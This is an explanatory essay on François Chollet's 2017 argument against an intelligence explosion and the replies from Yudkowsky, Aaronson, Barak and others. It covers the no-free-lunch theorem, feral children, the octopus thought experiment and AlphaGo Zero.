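# François Chollet's 2017 argument against an intelligence explosion, the replies, and how both have aged

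## The 2017 essay, its critics and what they disagreed about

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which a machine better than people at designing machines designs a better one, which does the same, and machines soon become far more intelligent than people. In late 2017 François Chollet, a Google software engineer known for creating Keras, a popular library for building neural networks, published an essay arguing that this will not happen. Several computer scientists and AI theorists replied in early December. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, who had been writing about self-improving machines since the late 1990s, wrote the longest reply.

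Both sides argued from cases, including octopuses, feral children, chess and Go programs, John von Neumann, and the growth of the world economy, and neither had a theory of intelligence that could be used to calculate whether an intelligence explosion could happen. Some of those cases have developed a good deal since 2017.

### Good's argument and the seed AI

I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computers, set out the idea of an intelligence explosion in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which later writers date to 1965. He opened by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. In the central passage, which Yudkowsky (2013) quotes in full in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any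 person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, the machine could design better machines, and there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. The first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

The definition implies a machine that can design a better machine, but it doesn't imply an explosion. If each generation's improvement is half the previous one's, the gains run 1, ½, ¼ and so on, and their total never reaches 2. The philosopher David Chalmers later supplied the premise Good needed, which he called the proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. A January 2018 post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) argued that machine design may well show diminishing returns,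 as chess does, and that this casts doubt on Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

Recursive self-improvement is the process in which an AI system helps to build a better AI system, which then helps to build the next. Yudkowsky named its starting point a "seed AI", meaning a first system able to start improving itself without outside help. In *Coding A Transhuman AI*, a mailing-list message from September 1998, he announced a half-finished treatise with the alternative title "The Art of Seed AIs". He credited the writer Max More with provoking it by disputing that human-level AI would lead to AI beyond that level. In a 2007 definition reprinted by Tom Cunningham in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Yudkowsky described a seed AI as an AI "designed for self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement". Writers often use "recursive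 self-improvement", "intelligence explosion" and "singularity" interchangeably, but *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) treats recursive self-improvement as the mechanism, an intelligence explosion as what happens if the mechanism runs away, and the singularity as the state at the end.

### What Chollet argued

Yudkowsky's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*, which MIRI published on 6 December 2017, quotes most of the essay passage by passage. Chollet argued against the idea that a seed AI slightly better than humans at general problem-solving would start to design better AIs and soon surpass people by orders of magnitude. Yudkowsky agreed that this was more or less what he had meant by "seed AI". Chollet's case against it was a chain of six claims.

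1. **There is no general intelligence.** Any intelligent system is good at particular problems in particular surroundings. An octopus is specialized in being an octopus, and a human in being human. Chollet cited the no-free-lunch theorem, a mathematical result that no problem-solving method beats chance across all possible problems. This is the thesis of situated intelligence: problem-solving ability exists only relative to a body, an environment, a culture and a set of problems.

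2. **The environment limits us, and the brain does not.** Children who grow up without human culture do not develop human intelligence. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago had no writing and a language of perhaps 5,000 words. People with extremely high IQs do not take over the world today. Improving a mind by tuning the brain alone is, in Chollet's comparison, like trying to raise a factory's output by speeding up the conveyor belt.

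3. **Human intelligence is mostly externalized.** It sits in books, mathematics, computers and institutions, and "our brains are modules in a cognitive system much larger than ourselves". In a passage that Flo Crivello, in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, quotes, Chollet supposed that one scientist's own thinking may matter to the whole process little more than one transistor matters to a chip.

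4. **No single brain has designed a greater one.** Billions of people have lived and none has done it. Civilization as a whole may do it, over a very long time. The resulting AIs will be in the position that individual humans are in now, and will not be able to build their own superiors either.

5. **Self-improving systems meet bottlenecks.** A bottleneck is a part of a system that limits the whole once the other parts have improved. Chollet observed that loops of self-improvement are everywhere: robots manufacture better robots, empires use their armies to acquire the means for larger armies, and investors reinvest their gains. In practice, he argued, such systems improve in a straight line or along an S-curve, because some other part holds them back or because opposing forces arise. Science was his main example.

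6. **Civilization already improves itself, and AI will be one more step.** The recursive loop has been running for a long time, at what Chollet called a roughly linear pace. AI will join it as earlier tools did.

Chollet conceded more than his conclusion suggests. He expected superhuman AI to come, "developed collectively over centuries", and he expected AIs to help build later AIs. He denied that one system could do the job alone and that there would be runaway progress. His first four claims, about where ability resides, bear on whether one system could do it alone. The fifth, about how feedback loops behave, bears on the pace, and it would hold even if the first four were all false.

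The fourth claim is the weakest as Chollet stated it. The fact that nobody has done something yet is poor evidence that nobody can. Crivello compared the argument to concluding, before anyone had run 100 metres in under ten seconds, that no human could. The fourth claim needs support from the third. If designing a mind takes a civilization's worth of accumulated tools and labour, there is a reason to expect any single mind to fail. The argument then depends on whether a machine could hold or replace that work. Crivello thought it could, because people can copy a working AI a million times, but not a gifted colleague.

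The December critics read the essay under the title "The impossibility of intelligence explosion"; a later version has "implausibility" instead. To defend "impossibility", Chollet would have to rule out every route to an explosion, and a critic could refute him with one coherent route. "Implausibility" is a claim about likelihood, so historical analogies and observed trends count as evidence, and a critic has to show that they support a different conclusion or are weak evidence. The essay's wording does not consistently fit either title. Chollet wrote that self-improving systems "cannot achieve exponential progress in practice", but in the next sentence he made the weaker claim, which his examples could support, that they "tend to" improve linearly or along an S-curve.

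### The replies of December 2017

Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist in Texas, was the first to reply, in one paragraph of *Quickies*, a post that also covered several other topics. He wrote that the essay had "profoundly annoyed" him, and he objected to its standard of proof. Computer scientists have an established way to show that something is impossible, which is to define a class of machines exactly and prove that none of them can do the task, and Chollet had done neither. Chollet also claimed that people of extraordinary intelligence do not get extraordinary results, and Aaronson offered von Neumann, Newton and Einstein as counterexamples in a bracketed note.

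Aaronson thought the essay contained some valuable critiques, but he found Chollet's certainty as unwarranted as the near-certainty of Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist who predicts a singularity. He said he did not know how many human abilities computers would match with a few more orders of magnitude in processing power. He had grown more concerned over the previous decade because known methods, run on faster computers with more data, had worked far better than he had reason to expect.

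Yudkowsky's MIRI reply followed on 6 December. Chollet had complained on Twitter that his critics offered only "braindead arguments and insults", and Yudkowsky wrote that Chollet deserved better. He then went through the essay almost line by line. The reply "doesn't try to carry the entire case for the intelligence explosion"; in it, Yudkowsky tests whether Chollet's arguments are valid. He wrote that an invalid argument for a true conclusion is still a bad argument, so Chollet's arguments could be bad even if an explosion were impossible. Yudkowsky makes his positive case in the 2013 paper and in an earlier debate with the economist Robin Hanson, which MIRI published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013; "foom" is slang for a very fast takeoff).

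He also conceded that science had, broadly, advanced at a steady rather than a quickening pace in recent history, but he blamed human bureaucracies, which he would not expect to hamper a single unified agent. He had come to regard recursive self-improvement as only one part of a wider question, which he called capability gain, about how the power of a thinking system grows with more resources and more optimization. His example was AlphaGo Zero, which had just reached superhuman strength at Go in three days without being anything like a seed AI. He rejected outright the idea that progress in general is linear. He wrote that a glance at world economic output was enough to refute it, and that even Hanson, his old opponent, would have "a coughing fit" at the idea.

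Boaz Barak, a theoretical computer scientist at Harvard, found the essay through Aaronson's post and expected to dislike it. On 9 December he wrote that he agreed with parts of it, though not with the title. He accepted that intelligence alone seldom explains a person's influence, and cited William James Sidis, an American child prodigy whose later life was sad. He disagreed with Chollet about the pace of science. Barak wrote that scientific progress has been accelerating because scientists use it to make more progress. For example, computer simulations help physicists, and quantum physics helps engineers build computers. He expected better tools to continue the acceleration, and saw little use in picturing AI as a new species of simulated geniuses.

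Barak accepted Chollet's picture of a civilization improving itself through its tools but rejected the idea that its progress is linear. Neither the third nor the sixth claim requires linear progress, so if Barak is right about acceleration, Chollet can still be right about where intelligence resides and wrong about how fast it grows.

On LessWrong, the discussion forum that Yudkowsky founded, a member posted the essay under the heading *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion*, disagreeing with its central argument but recommending it as instructive. Most of those who replied were less generous. One parodied the second claim by arguing that, since nobody can operate a computer without a keyboard, a faster processor will bring no gain until someone upgrades the keyboard too. Another went through the arguments in turn and accepted only the section on bottlenecks and opposing forces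 as a valid argument against an explosion, adding that Hanson had made the same argument years before. That judgement carries some weight because the commenter was unsympathetic to the essay. It also fits the structure of the chain, since the fifth claim is the one that does not depend on the others.

### Chimpanzees and supernovas

Yudkowsky uses two rebuttals repeatedly in his reply. He modelled one on a standard response to people who invoke Gödel's theorem against the possibility of machine intelligence, which is to ask why their argument does not rule out human intelligence too. Yudkowsky similarly asks why an argument against superhuman intelligence would not also show that humans cannot be much more capable than chimpanzees. The test is to replace "human" with "chimpanzee" and "superhuman AI" with "human" in the argument. If the premises remain true but the conclusion becomes false,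 the inference is flawed.

Several of Chollet's arguments fail this test because they would also have ruled out humans far surpassing chimpanzees. He argues that the smartest humans do not have proportionally exceptional power, but the smartest chimpanzees don't build rockets, and people have still walked on the Moon. He also argues that a brain with smarter parts has more trouble coordinating them, which should have stopped the human brain as well. His claim that every mind is limited by the larger system it belongs to applies equally to a chimpanzee in a forest.

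Chollet could answer one point with his third claim, about accumulated culture. People with modern brains lived for most of 200,000 years without going near the Moon, and accumulated culture is what eventually took them there. *The intelligence explosion revisited* (2018), a journal article, separates "intelligence", an individual's cognitive capacity, from "techne", the wider ability to solve problems with the help of artifacts. On that view, most of the difference between a hunter-gatherer and an astronaut is techne. But chimpanzees have lived in human households and laboratories without picking up mathematics, so the ability to absorb and extend a culture depends on the brain. The comparison between chimpanzees and humans does show that a change in brains can make a new kind of progress possible. It shows nothing about self-improvement, because humans evolved by natural selection over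 millions of years and were not designed by a less intelligent species.

Yudkowsky's other move is to accuse Chollet of the "harmless supernova fallacy", his label for arguments that would prove almost any physical phenomenon harmless, even an exploding star. The label comes from *Harmless supernova fallacy* (Yudkowsky, 2017), a page on the explanatory website Arbital. The copy on LessWrong, *Harmless supernova*, lists six variants, and Yudkowsky accused Chollet of two of them, each more than once.

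Yudkowsky objected that the fifth claim relies on the argument "bounded, therefore harmless". By the same reasoning, a flame-retardant suit would protect someone from a supernova because a supernova is not infinitely hot. He agreed that a self-improving AI would run into limits, since it cannot expand faster than light or use more atoms than there are, but said a limit may be far above anything people could cope with. He made the same objection to the claim that a mind needs experience of its environment. He accepted that some experience is necessary, but said it does not follow that the amount is large or that gathering it takes thirty years rather than three days.

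Yudkowsky answered the sixth claim, that the world is already full of self-improving systems, by comparing it to the argument that society could manage a supernova because it already manages hydrogen bombs, which also release heat by fusion. He called this kind of argument "precedented, therefore harmless". He agreed that such systems are common if any positive feedback loop counts as "self-improving", including the cascade of neutrons in a nuclear weapon, but said that these loops run at very different speeds. Signals also travel much faster between transistors than between neurons, and he saw no reason to expect a loop made of transistors to run at the same speed as one made of neurons.

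Both charges are fair, within limits. Chollet did not estimate how capable a system could become despite his bottlenecks, and without an estimate, the existence of a bottleneck settles little. But the label applies only to arguments that vague. A critic who could show that a particular input, such as computing power or the time that experiments take, limits the gain to a factor of two or three would be committing no fallacy. Likewise, placing AI in the same category as writing and the computer does not prove that it will behave as they did, nor does Yudkowsky's remark about speed prove otherwise, so both the size of the gain and the comparison with earlier technologies still have to be judged on evidence.

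### Three questions inside one dispute

In much of the exchange, the two men don't address each other's arguments, often because they are answering different questions. They could be asking whether AI can speed up AI research at all, whether the speed-up compounds, so that each gain makes the next one larger or quicker to arrive, or how far the process could go before something stops it. Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" happen and the claim of its "impossibility" both cover all three questions without separating them.

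The essay is ambiguous about whether better or faster minds would speed up AI research. Chollet expected AIs to help build later AIs, but he also wrote that "our brains themselves were never a significant bottleneck in the AI-design process", which implies that better or faster brains would add little. Yudkowsky called this startling and asked readers to imagine that AI researchers' brains ran 1,000 times faster in a virtual world, with access to computers there but no new experiments in physics or biology. He guessed that progress might go 50 times faster, and that processors 1,000 times as fast, with the researchers unchanged, would speed it up by a factor of 5 at most. The first guess allows for bottlenecks, since 95 per cent of the extra thinking speed is lost, but a factor of 50 would still be enormous. It would also be a single gain from outside, since the faster progress in the example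 isn't used to make the brains faster still.

Yudkowsky's 2013 paper describes compounding more precisely, in terms borrowed from the first artificial nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in December 1942. The key number was *k*, the average number of further neutrons each neutron produced through fission. The reaction dies away if *k* is below 1 and grows by itself if *k* is above 1. In Chicago, *k* was 1.0006 and the neutron level doubled every two minutes; in a bomb, *k* may be about 2.3. Yudkowsky asked what the corresponding number is when a system uses its thinking to improve its own thinking, and sketched three possibilities.

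If *k* is below 1, the result is an "intelligence fizzle". Suppose, for example, that work *w* yields an improvement of only log(*w*). A system that does 1,000 units of work gains about 6.908 units (taking natural logarithms). If it adds those to its effort and tries again, it gains about 6.915, so reinvestment has added almost nothing. If *k* is slightly above 1, the result is "combustion", in which AIs join the world economy, growth speeds up gradually, and no single system dominates. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson, who predicted that the economy would eventually double in between a month and a year. If *k* is well above 1 and a system can reinvest its gains at once, without waiting for new chip factories, the result is an explosion.

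Chollet's sixth claim resembles the combustion scenario in that civilization as a whole drives progress, but Chollet expected much slower growth. The combustion scenario starts with exponential growth and accelerates from there, while Chollet held that the loop had produced only linear progress and would continue to do so. This is why Yudkowsky could expect Hanson to object too, and why refuting the claim of linear progress would not settle whether to expect combustion or explosion.

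The chimpanzee question and the "bounded" fallacy both concern how far an intelligence explosion could go. Chollet wrote that the environment sets a "hard limit" on any individual mind. The chimpanzee's case suggests that such limits move when the mind changes, and nobody disputes that physics sets an outer limit. Neither man offered a measurement of the range between these limits, and they argued little about dates. The LessWrong list *Criticisms of intelligence explosion* distinguishes whether an explosion is plausible from whether it is likely within 150 years, and the 2017 exchange is almost wholly about plausibility.

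Later writers have begun to specify which kind of self-improvement they mean. In 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, distinguished between "maximalist" self-improvement, in which an AI designs its successor by itself, and a "prosaic" kind, in which AI laboratories become steadily more productive. Cunningham's list includes both definitions. Sceptics have adjusted their arguments accordingly. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, finds the sceptical case strongest against systems that train on their own output with no outside signal, and notes that no result in that literature limits what modest self-improvement under human direction might achieve. A laboratory working several times faster with AI help would therefore be strong evidence against Chollet's remark that brains were never the bottleneck, but much weaker evidence against his sixth claim, in which people and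 their AIs go on improving AI together.

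## The no-free-lunch theorem and the human brain in an octopus's body

Chollet wrote that we know "for a fact" from the no-free-lunch theorem that there is no general intelligence. He also gave two biological examples, a thought experiment about a human brain in an octopus's body and reports of children who grew up in the wild. The theorem is correct, but it concerns an average over all possible problems, almost none of which any person or machine will ever face. The biological examples fit his conclusion better, but they are evidence about how human brains develop, which is a narrower subject than intelligence.

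### What the theorem proves

David Wolpert and William Macready proved the theorem in the 1990s. It concerns search, which here means trying one input after another to find a good value of an unknown function. According to *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014), all search methods perform equally well when their performance is averaged over every function from one finite set to another, with each function counted equally.

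A small example shows why. Suppose each of three closed boxes either holds a coin or is empty, and all eight possible arrangements count equally. Someone opens the first box and finds a coin. Four arrangements are still possible. The second box holds a coin in two of them, and so does the third, so the find gives no reason to prefer either box. The same is true after any series of finds, however many boxes there are, so no search method can beat opening boxes at random on average.

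Chollet paraphrased the theorem correctly. He concluded from it that general intelligence does not exist, and that intelligence "can only be understood with respect to a specific problem". This conclusion follows only if a general intelligence would have to do well on all possible problems, counted equally. Chollet did not argue for that premise, and few people who use the word "general" would accept it. Aaronson called the theorem trivial because it only rules out beating brute-force search on random instances of a problem.

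Wolpert doesn't read his theorem as a description of the world either. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), he wrote that the theorems should "in no sense" be taken as advocating a uniform distribution over problems, which he treats as a mathematical tool. Researchers normally choose between prediction methods by testing each on unseen data and keeping the one with the fewest errors. Wolpert imagines a scientist who keeps the one with the most errors. Averaged uniformly over all possible problems, this scientist does as well as everyone else. If that average were the right test of a mind, it would rule out good scientific method as well as general intelligence.

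In *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Igel and Toussaint describe exactly when the no-free-lunch result holds. For any finite set of functions, all search methods perform equally well on average if and only if every function in the set is equally likely and the set is "closed under permutation", meaning that shuffling a function's values among its inputs always gives another function in the set. Maps of terrain fail this condition because neighbouring points on a hillside have similar heights, and a shuffled map would show random spikes instead. Igel and Toussaint conclude that the sets of problems people meet in practice are unlikely to satisfy it.

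That argument against Chollet is incomplete. Wolpert also warns that even if the world's problems are shown to be non-uniform, this doesn't justify any particular method, because the method could be badly matched to the regularities that exist. Anyone who calls one mind more general than another has to name the regularities and show that the mind can exploit them.

### Four ways to predict a coin

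Yudkowsky does this in the MIRI reply with rules for predicting the flips of a coin that may be biased. The simplest rule gives every flip a 0.73 probability of heads, regardless of earlier results. If the coin does land heads 73 per cent of the time, no rule can do better.

Laplace's rule of succession assumes less about the coin, only that it has some fixed frequency of heads and that every frequency from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After *M* heads and *N* tails, the probability of heads on the next flip is (*M* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 2). Before any flips this is 1/2, and after four heads and no tails it is 5/6. After 150 heads and 75 tails it is 151/227, or about 0.665, very close to the observed two thirds. With a 73 per cent coin, Laplace's rule gets to around 3/4 within the first dozen flips and settles near 0.73 after a couple of hundred. With a coin that lands heads 7 per cent of the time,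 its estimate settles near 0.07, while the fixed rule keeps giving heads a probability of 0.73.

Laplace's rule ignores the order of the flips. If they run HTTHTTHTT and so on, its probability of heads approaches 1/3 on every flip, whereas a person soon notices the repetition and predicts each flip almost with certainty. Solomonoff induction, a theoretical method from the 1960s that no real computer can carry out, can also learn such patterns. It starts with every computer program that could generate a sequence of flips and gives shorter programs more weight, halving the weight for each extra bit of length. It then drops the programs that the flips contradict. Given enough flips, it learns any sequence that a short program can generate.

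Suppose each predictor always calls the side it considers more likely, and a 1 in the digits of pi counts as heads. In the long run, the predictors' percentages of correct calls would be as follows.

| Sequence | Always 0.73 | Laplace's rule | Attentive person | Solomonoff induction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin, 73% heads | 73 | 73 | 73 | 73 |
| Coin, 7% heads | 7 | 93 | 93 | 93 |
| HTTHTTHTT… | 33 | 67 | 100 | 100 |
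| Binary digits of pi | about 50 | about 50 | about 50 | 100 |
| Fair coin | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

In every row, the scores stay level or rise from left to right. This is what Yudkowsky means by an ordering from less general to more general. Each predictor can handle the environments that the previous one could, and more. The more general predictor has a small disadvantage, because it needs some flips to learn what is built into a specialist.

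The ordering does not contradict the theorem. If every flip in a sequence is the opposite of what Laplace's rule predicts, the rule is wrong every time. Over all possible sequences, such failures exactly cancel the rule's gains. The ordering therefore depends on the world producing patterned sequences more often than ones that defeat the rule. Yudkowsky takes this from experience, where another head is more likely than a tail after a million heads in a row. If every possible sequence were equally likely, the odds would still be even.

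Wolpert could object that this is an assumption, and he makes the same objection to earlier attempts to refute the theorem that use the theory behind Solomonoff induction. He is right that nobody can prove this assumption without relying on past experience, which is David Hume's problem of induction. But the objection doesn't help Chollet, because his own arguments from octopuses, children and the history of science also assume that the past is a guide to the future.

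### How much order there is in real problems

Coin flips are a simple example, and the regularities in images, speech and airline timetables might have so little in common that each needs its own kind of learner. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*. They measured order by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the data. Almost all random data is incompressible, and fewer than one random string in a million can be shortened by 21 bits or more. Real datasets compress heavily, so they cannot be typical of the data the theorem averages over.

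Goldblum and colleagues then took convolutional networks, which engineers designed for recognizing images, and gave them tables of data about advertising clicks and flight delays, laid out as if the numbers were pixels. The tables had no spatial structure, yet the networks learned to make good predictions on new cases. Language models, including untrained ones with random settings, also assigned higher probabilities to simple sequences than to complicated ones. Goldblum and colleagues conclude that real problems share much of their structure, and that one learner biased towards simplicity can work on many of them. People collect datasets when they expect to find a pattern, so these results may overstate how orderly the world is, but they are still good evidence about the problems that people want solved.

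The argument from the theorem came up again in December 2025, when Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that general intelligence does not exist and that people only seem general to themselves. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports the reply of Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Hassabis accepted that any finite system must specialize to some degree in what it learns, but said LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He said a brain is general because, with enough time, memory and data, it could in principle learn anything a computer can compute.

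LeCun and three co-authors answered Hassabis in a position paper, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They point out that real brains have limited time, memory and attention, and so can deal with only "a tiny sliver of possible problems". Hassabis's "in principle" does leave out a lot, since nobody has unlimited time. But they get the tiny sliver by again counting all possible functions equally. Nearly all of those functions are noise that nothing could learn, so an octopus, a person and Solomonoff induction all score close to zero, and the count can't distinguish them.

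Chess is a better example for their side. They argue that Magnus Carlsen, whom many people consider the greatest chess player ever, is good only by human standards, since it is not hard to write a program that plays far better. On the podcast, LeCun attributed people's weakness at chess to their lack of the memory needed to search through many lines of play. The example shows that human ability is uneven even on problems with plenty of structure. But it also poses a problem for Chollet's larger argument, because machines have a lot of room to surpass people at tasks that all people do poorly.

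### A brain in the wrong body

Chollet's octopus example does not depend on the theorem. He asked whether a newly made human brain, placed in the body of an octopus at the bottom of the sea, would learn to use its eight limbs or survive more than a few days. He wrote that a human brain has built-in expectations of hands that grasp, a mouth that sucks and eyes in a moving head, and that it needs these expectations to take control of a body.

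Yudkowsky answers with the coin rules. The part of the brain that controls movement might be like the fixed rule, unable to learn to control any body but its own. Or it might be like Laplace's rule, as if it had already seen 72 heads and 26 tails. It would then start with an estimate of 0.73. If the true frequency is 0.07, it can still learn, but a strong built-in expectation slows it down. Yudkowsky thought another thousand flips might be enough, but they would bring the estimate down only to 0.13, and reaching 0.08 would take about 6,500 flips. Nobody knows which of the two descriptions fits the human brain.

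Yudkowsky also doubts that the answer matters much, asking "So what?" if an AI needed three days to learn to use an octopus's body. People can learn to control things that are nothing like their bodies, such as cars and aeroplanes, by using the rest of their intelligence. He expects that people at a console would learn to steer an octopus-like robot, and if that failed, they could train a program to do it with Keras, Chollet's deep-learning library. Training a program is closest to what a seed AI would do, since the AI would build a controller rather than depend on its own reflexes.

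This is a good reply to the claim that a mind can work only in the body it developed for. But it leaves open whether a mind could have developed with no body at all. The octopus example doesn't settle that either, because the transplanted brain always has a body.

### Children without human culture

Chollet's other example, feral children, is meant to show that human intelligence does not develop without human culture. He wrote that such children effectively become animals and can no longer learn language when they return. He acknowledged that evidence was scarce, and it is also very poor. The best-known case, of two girls named Amala and Kamala whom wolves supposedly raised in Bengal, depends entirely on the word of the clergyman who ran their orphanage. The French surgeon Serge Aroles spent years checking reports of feral children from 1304 to 1954 against archives and accepted only one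 as authentic. Its subject, Marie-Angélique Memmie Le Blanc, lived wild in France for ten years in the eighteenth century and later learned to read and write. Some scholars doubt parts of her story too, and she was about nine when it began, so she had already spent her early childhood among people.

Even in genuine cases, the cause is hard to identify. Some families may have abandoned children because they were already disabled, and most of the children went hungry. Genie, a Californian girl whose father kept her shut in a room from the age of about 20 months until she was 13, suffered malnutrition and severe abuse as well as isolation.

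Deaf children provide cleaner evidence. Nearly every hearing child learns a language from the people nearby, so researchers cannot test in the general population whether a first language has to come early, as *First language acquisition differs from second language acquisition in prelingually deaf signers* explains. Some deaf children with loving families, however, encounter no language they can perceive until they start school. *American Sign Language Syntax and Analogical Reasoning Skills*, a study of more than 600 deaf schoolchildren, cites two decades of research in which people who learned their first language later had a weaker command of it. The study also links early signing to better analogical reasoning, which supports Chollet's view that culture contributes to thought as well as to knowledge.

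Romania's orphanages provided another natural experiment. Under the Ceaușescu regime, infants lay in cots with few toys and little human contact, and after its fall in 1989 British families adopted some of them. Mackes, Golm and colleagues scanned the brains of 67 of these adoptees as young adults and compared them with those of 21 adoptees from Britain who had not been deprived (*Early childhood deprivation is associated with alterations in adult brain structure*, 2020). The Romanian group's brains were 8.6 per cent smaller, and their IQ scores averaged about 11 points lower. Each extra month in an institution was associated with a further reduction in brain size of about 0.27 per cent. Yet most adoptees in the wider study, some of whom had spent more than three years in an orphanage, were within the normal cognitive range by adulthood.

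In a separate project in Bucharest, researchers moved children from institutions into foster care. *How Early Experience Shapes Human Development* reports that the move helped language most if it came before about 15 months of age, and IQ most if it came before about 24 months.

These studies support a weaker claim than Chollet's, that a human brain needs language and care early in life and suffers lasting harm without them. But the adoptees still had human intelligence after severe deprivation, and an ordinary home was enough for most of them to recover much of what they had lost. Part of the harm may also be to the brain itself, since the difference in brain volume accounts for about half of the IQ gap in the statistical model of Mackes and colleagues.

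The need for culture also doesn't show how much of intelligence is stored in culture. Yudkowsky compares it with vision. The visual cortex doesn't develop properly without light, but that doesn't mean the environment supplies the whole ability to see. Evolution tends to rely on whatever is always present, and children have always had light and other people around them. He argues that if one child in ten had grown up in the dark, a brain that wired itself for sight without light would probably have evolved. An engineer building an AI doesn't have to copy the dependence on the environment that evolution produced.

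### Minds without bodies

Chollet says intelligence depends on its situation, and his examples of feral children and the octopus concern different parts of that situation. A child in the forest has a human body and a rich physical environment, and lacks only culture. A large language model, a neural network that learns to predict text, is nearly the reverse. It has no limbs, senses or childhood, but it has an enormous amount of written culture. If intelligence needed a particular body, such a model should be unable to do intellectual work.

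LeCun calls language models a dead end on the way to human-level intelligence, but he accepts that they are strong where language supports reasoning. He named code, mathematics and law as examples in a February 2026 speech in India, reported in Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, are also used beyond text. Goldblum and colleagues describe how they have replaced separate specialized systems for many kinds of data.

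LeCun does not regard this as real intelligence. In The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity*, he argues that intelligence is the ability to solve new problems without prior training, not stored knowledge or learned skills. A defender of Chollet could add that the models draw indirectly on bodily experience, because people with bodies wrote the text. Both points affect how much credit a model deserves for its abilities, but neither means that it needs a body of its own to write a program or check a proof.

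Physical work is different. In the same speech, LeCun said that no robot could yet do what a cat can do, by which he meant basic physical understanding and control, not high-level reasoning. Goldfeder and colleagues connect the lag with Moravec's paradox, the observation that chess is easy for computers and walking is hard, while the opposite is true for people. Our ability to move evolved over a very long time and our ability to play chess hardly evolved at all, so people underrate how difficult movement is. LeCun's comparison is a judgement, not a test result, and he has founded a company to build an alternative to language models. Still, it fits Chollet's view, which would predict that software trained on text is weakest where text is a poor substitute for handling things.

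The lag may have more to do with data than with bodies. LeCun estimates that all the public text on the internet, about 10¹⁴ bytes, is roughly as much data as a child sees in its first four years, or as people upload to YouTube in half an hour. He proposes building a "world model", a system that learns from sensory data to predict the consequences of actions. It would need a great deal of experience of the physical world, but it could get much of that from video and would not need a human body, or any single body. If world models succeed, they will confirm that experience matters and weaken the claim that it has to come through a particular kind of body.

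### General as a matter of degree

Chollet has himself described generality as a matter of degree. In a later interview, the Lex Fridman Podcast's *François Chollet*, he said that all intelligent systems have "some degree of generality" but are always specialized in one category of problems. He said that people are born with assumptions about objects, time and the goals of others, and that they are poor at planning over decades. In 2019 he defined intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, which also allows one system to be more general than another.

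On this reading, much of the first claim is true. Every learner needs assumptions that suit its problems, and *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) is right that "general learning" means nothing until someone specifies a range of tasks. Learners also need some experience, and humans are worse than cheap machines at some useful tasks. Goldfeder and colleagues add that, with limited resources, a system that concentrates on a few tasks will usually beat one that spreads its resources over many.

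None of this prevents a machine from being more general than a person, but an intelligence explosion may not require that. It may only require a machine that is very good at designing AI, which is one field, though a broad one. Yudkowsky suggests that an AI might be specialized for programming, which natural selection never shaped human brains to do. If specialized systems do outperform general ones, as Goldfeder and colleagues expect, a system specialized in AI research is among those a laboratory would most want to build.

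The coin table also bears on Chollet's comparison between tuning a brain and speeding up a factory's conveyor belt. Replacing the fixed rule with Laplace's raises the score on the 7 per cent coin from 7 to 93, with the same coin and the same number of flips. No change of rule raises the score on a fair coin. A better mind in the same surroundings can therefore gain a great deal or nothing, depending on how much pattern its predecessors have missed. Neither the theorem nor the octopus example shows how much pattern human researchers are still missing in AI design.

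## AlphaGo Zero, human genius and what one mind can do

In two of his arguments, Chollet infers limits on machines from limits on people. One rests on the lives of people with very high IQs, and the other on the fact that no individual has designed a mind greater than their own. Yudkowsky answered both with AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that the London laboratory DeepMind had announced in October 2017, seven weeks before he wrote.

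### Very clever people

In a passage that the MIRI reply quotes, Chollet wrote that if the brain were the "defining factor" in solving problems, people with IQs far outside the normal range would solve problems that others thought unsolvable and would take over the world. Since they don't, he extrapolated that an AI with a superhuman brain, placed in a human body in the modern world, would probably do no better than a smart person living now.

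Chollet had written that exceptionally intelligent people do not solve major outstanding problems. Aaronson replied with three who did, "von Neumann? Newton? Einstein?" But none of them took over the world, and a list of famous scientists can't show how often high intelligence leads to achievement, because it leaves out equally clever people whom nobody remembers. Boaz Barak's example of Sidis, a prodigy who achieved little as an adult, supports Chollet but is only one case. Barak's conclusion that intelligence is rarely enough by itself is modest and probably right.

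Yudkowsky thought the extrapolation was the bigger mistake. Einstein's brain was not 100 times larger than other people's, or 10,000 times faster, and Yudkowsky argued from genetics that it could not have contained much new machinery either. Suppose an ability needs ten inherited parts, and half the population carries each one. Only one person in 1,024 would have all ten, too few for natural selection to favour the parts strongly. Complex machinery therefore has to be nearly universal in a species that reproduces sexually. Yudkowsky compared people to cars of the same make and model, with the same engine and slightly different trim.

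His argument still allows for differences of degree, such as a better memory. But when those differences are small, upbringing, health and luck can easily hide their effect on people's lives, even if a much larger difference in the brain would have a huge effect. Yudkowsky also put the point in terms of probability. He imagined a world in which a mind 100 times the size of von Neumann's, running a million times faster, could do extraordinary things. That world's von Neumann would look just like ours, so observing ours is little evidence about whether we live in that world.

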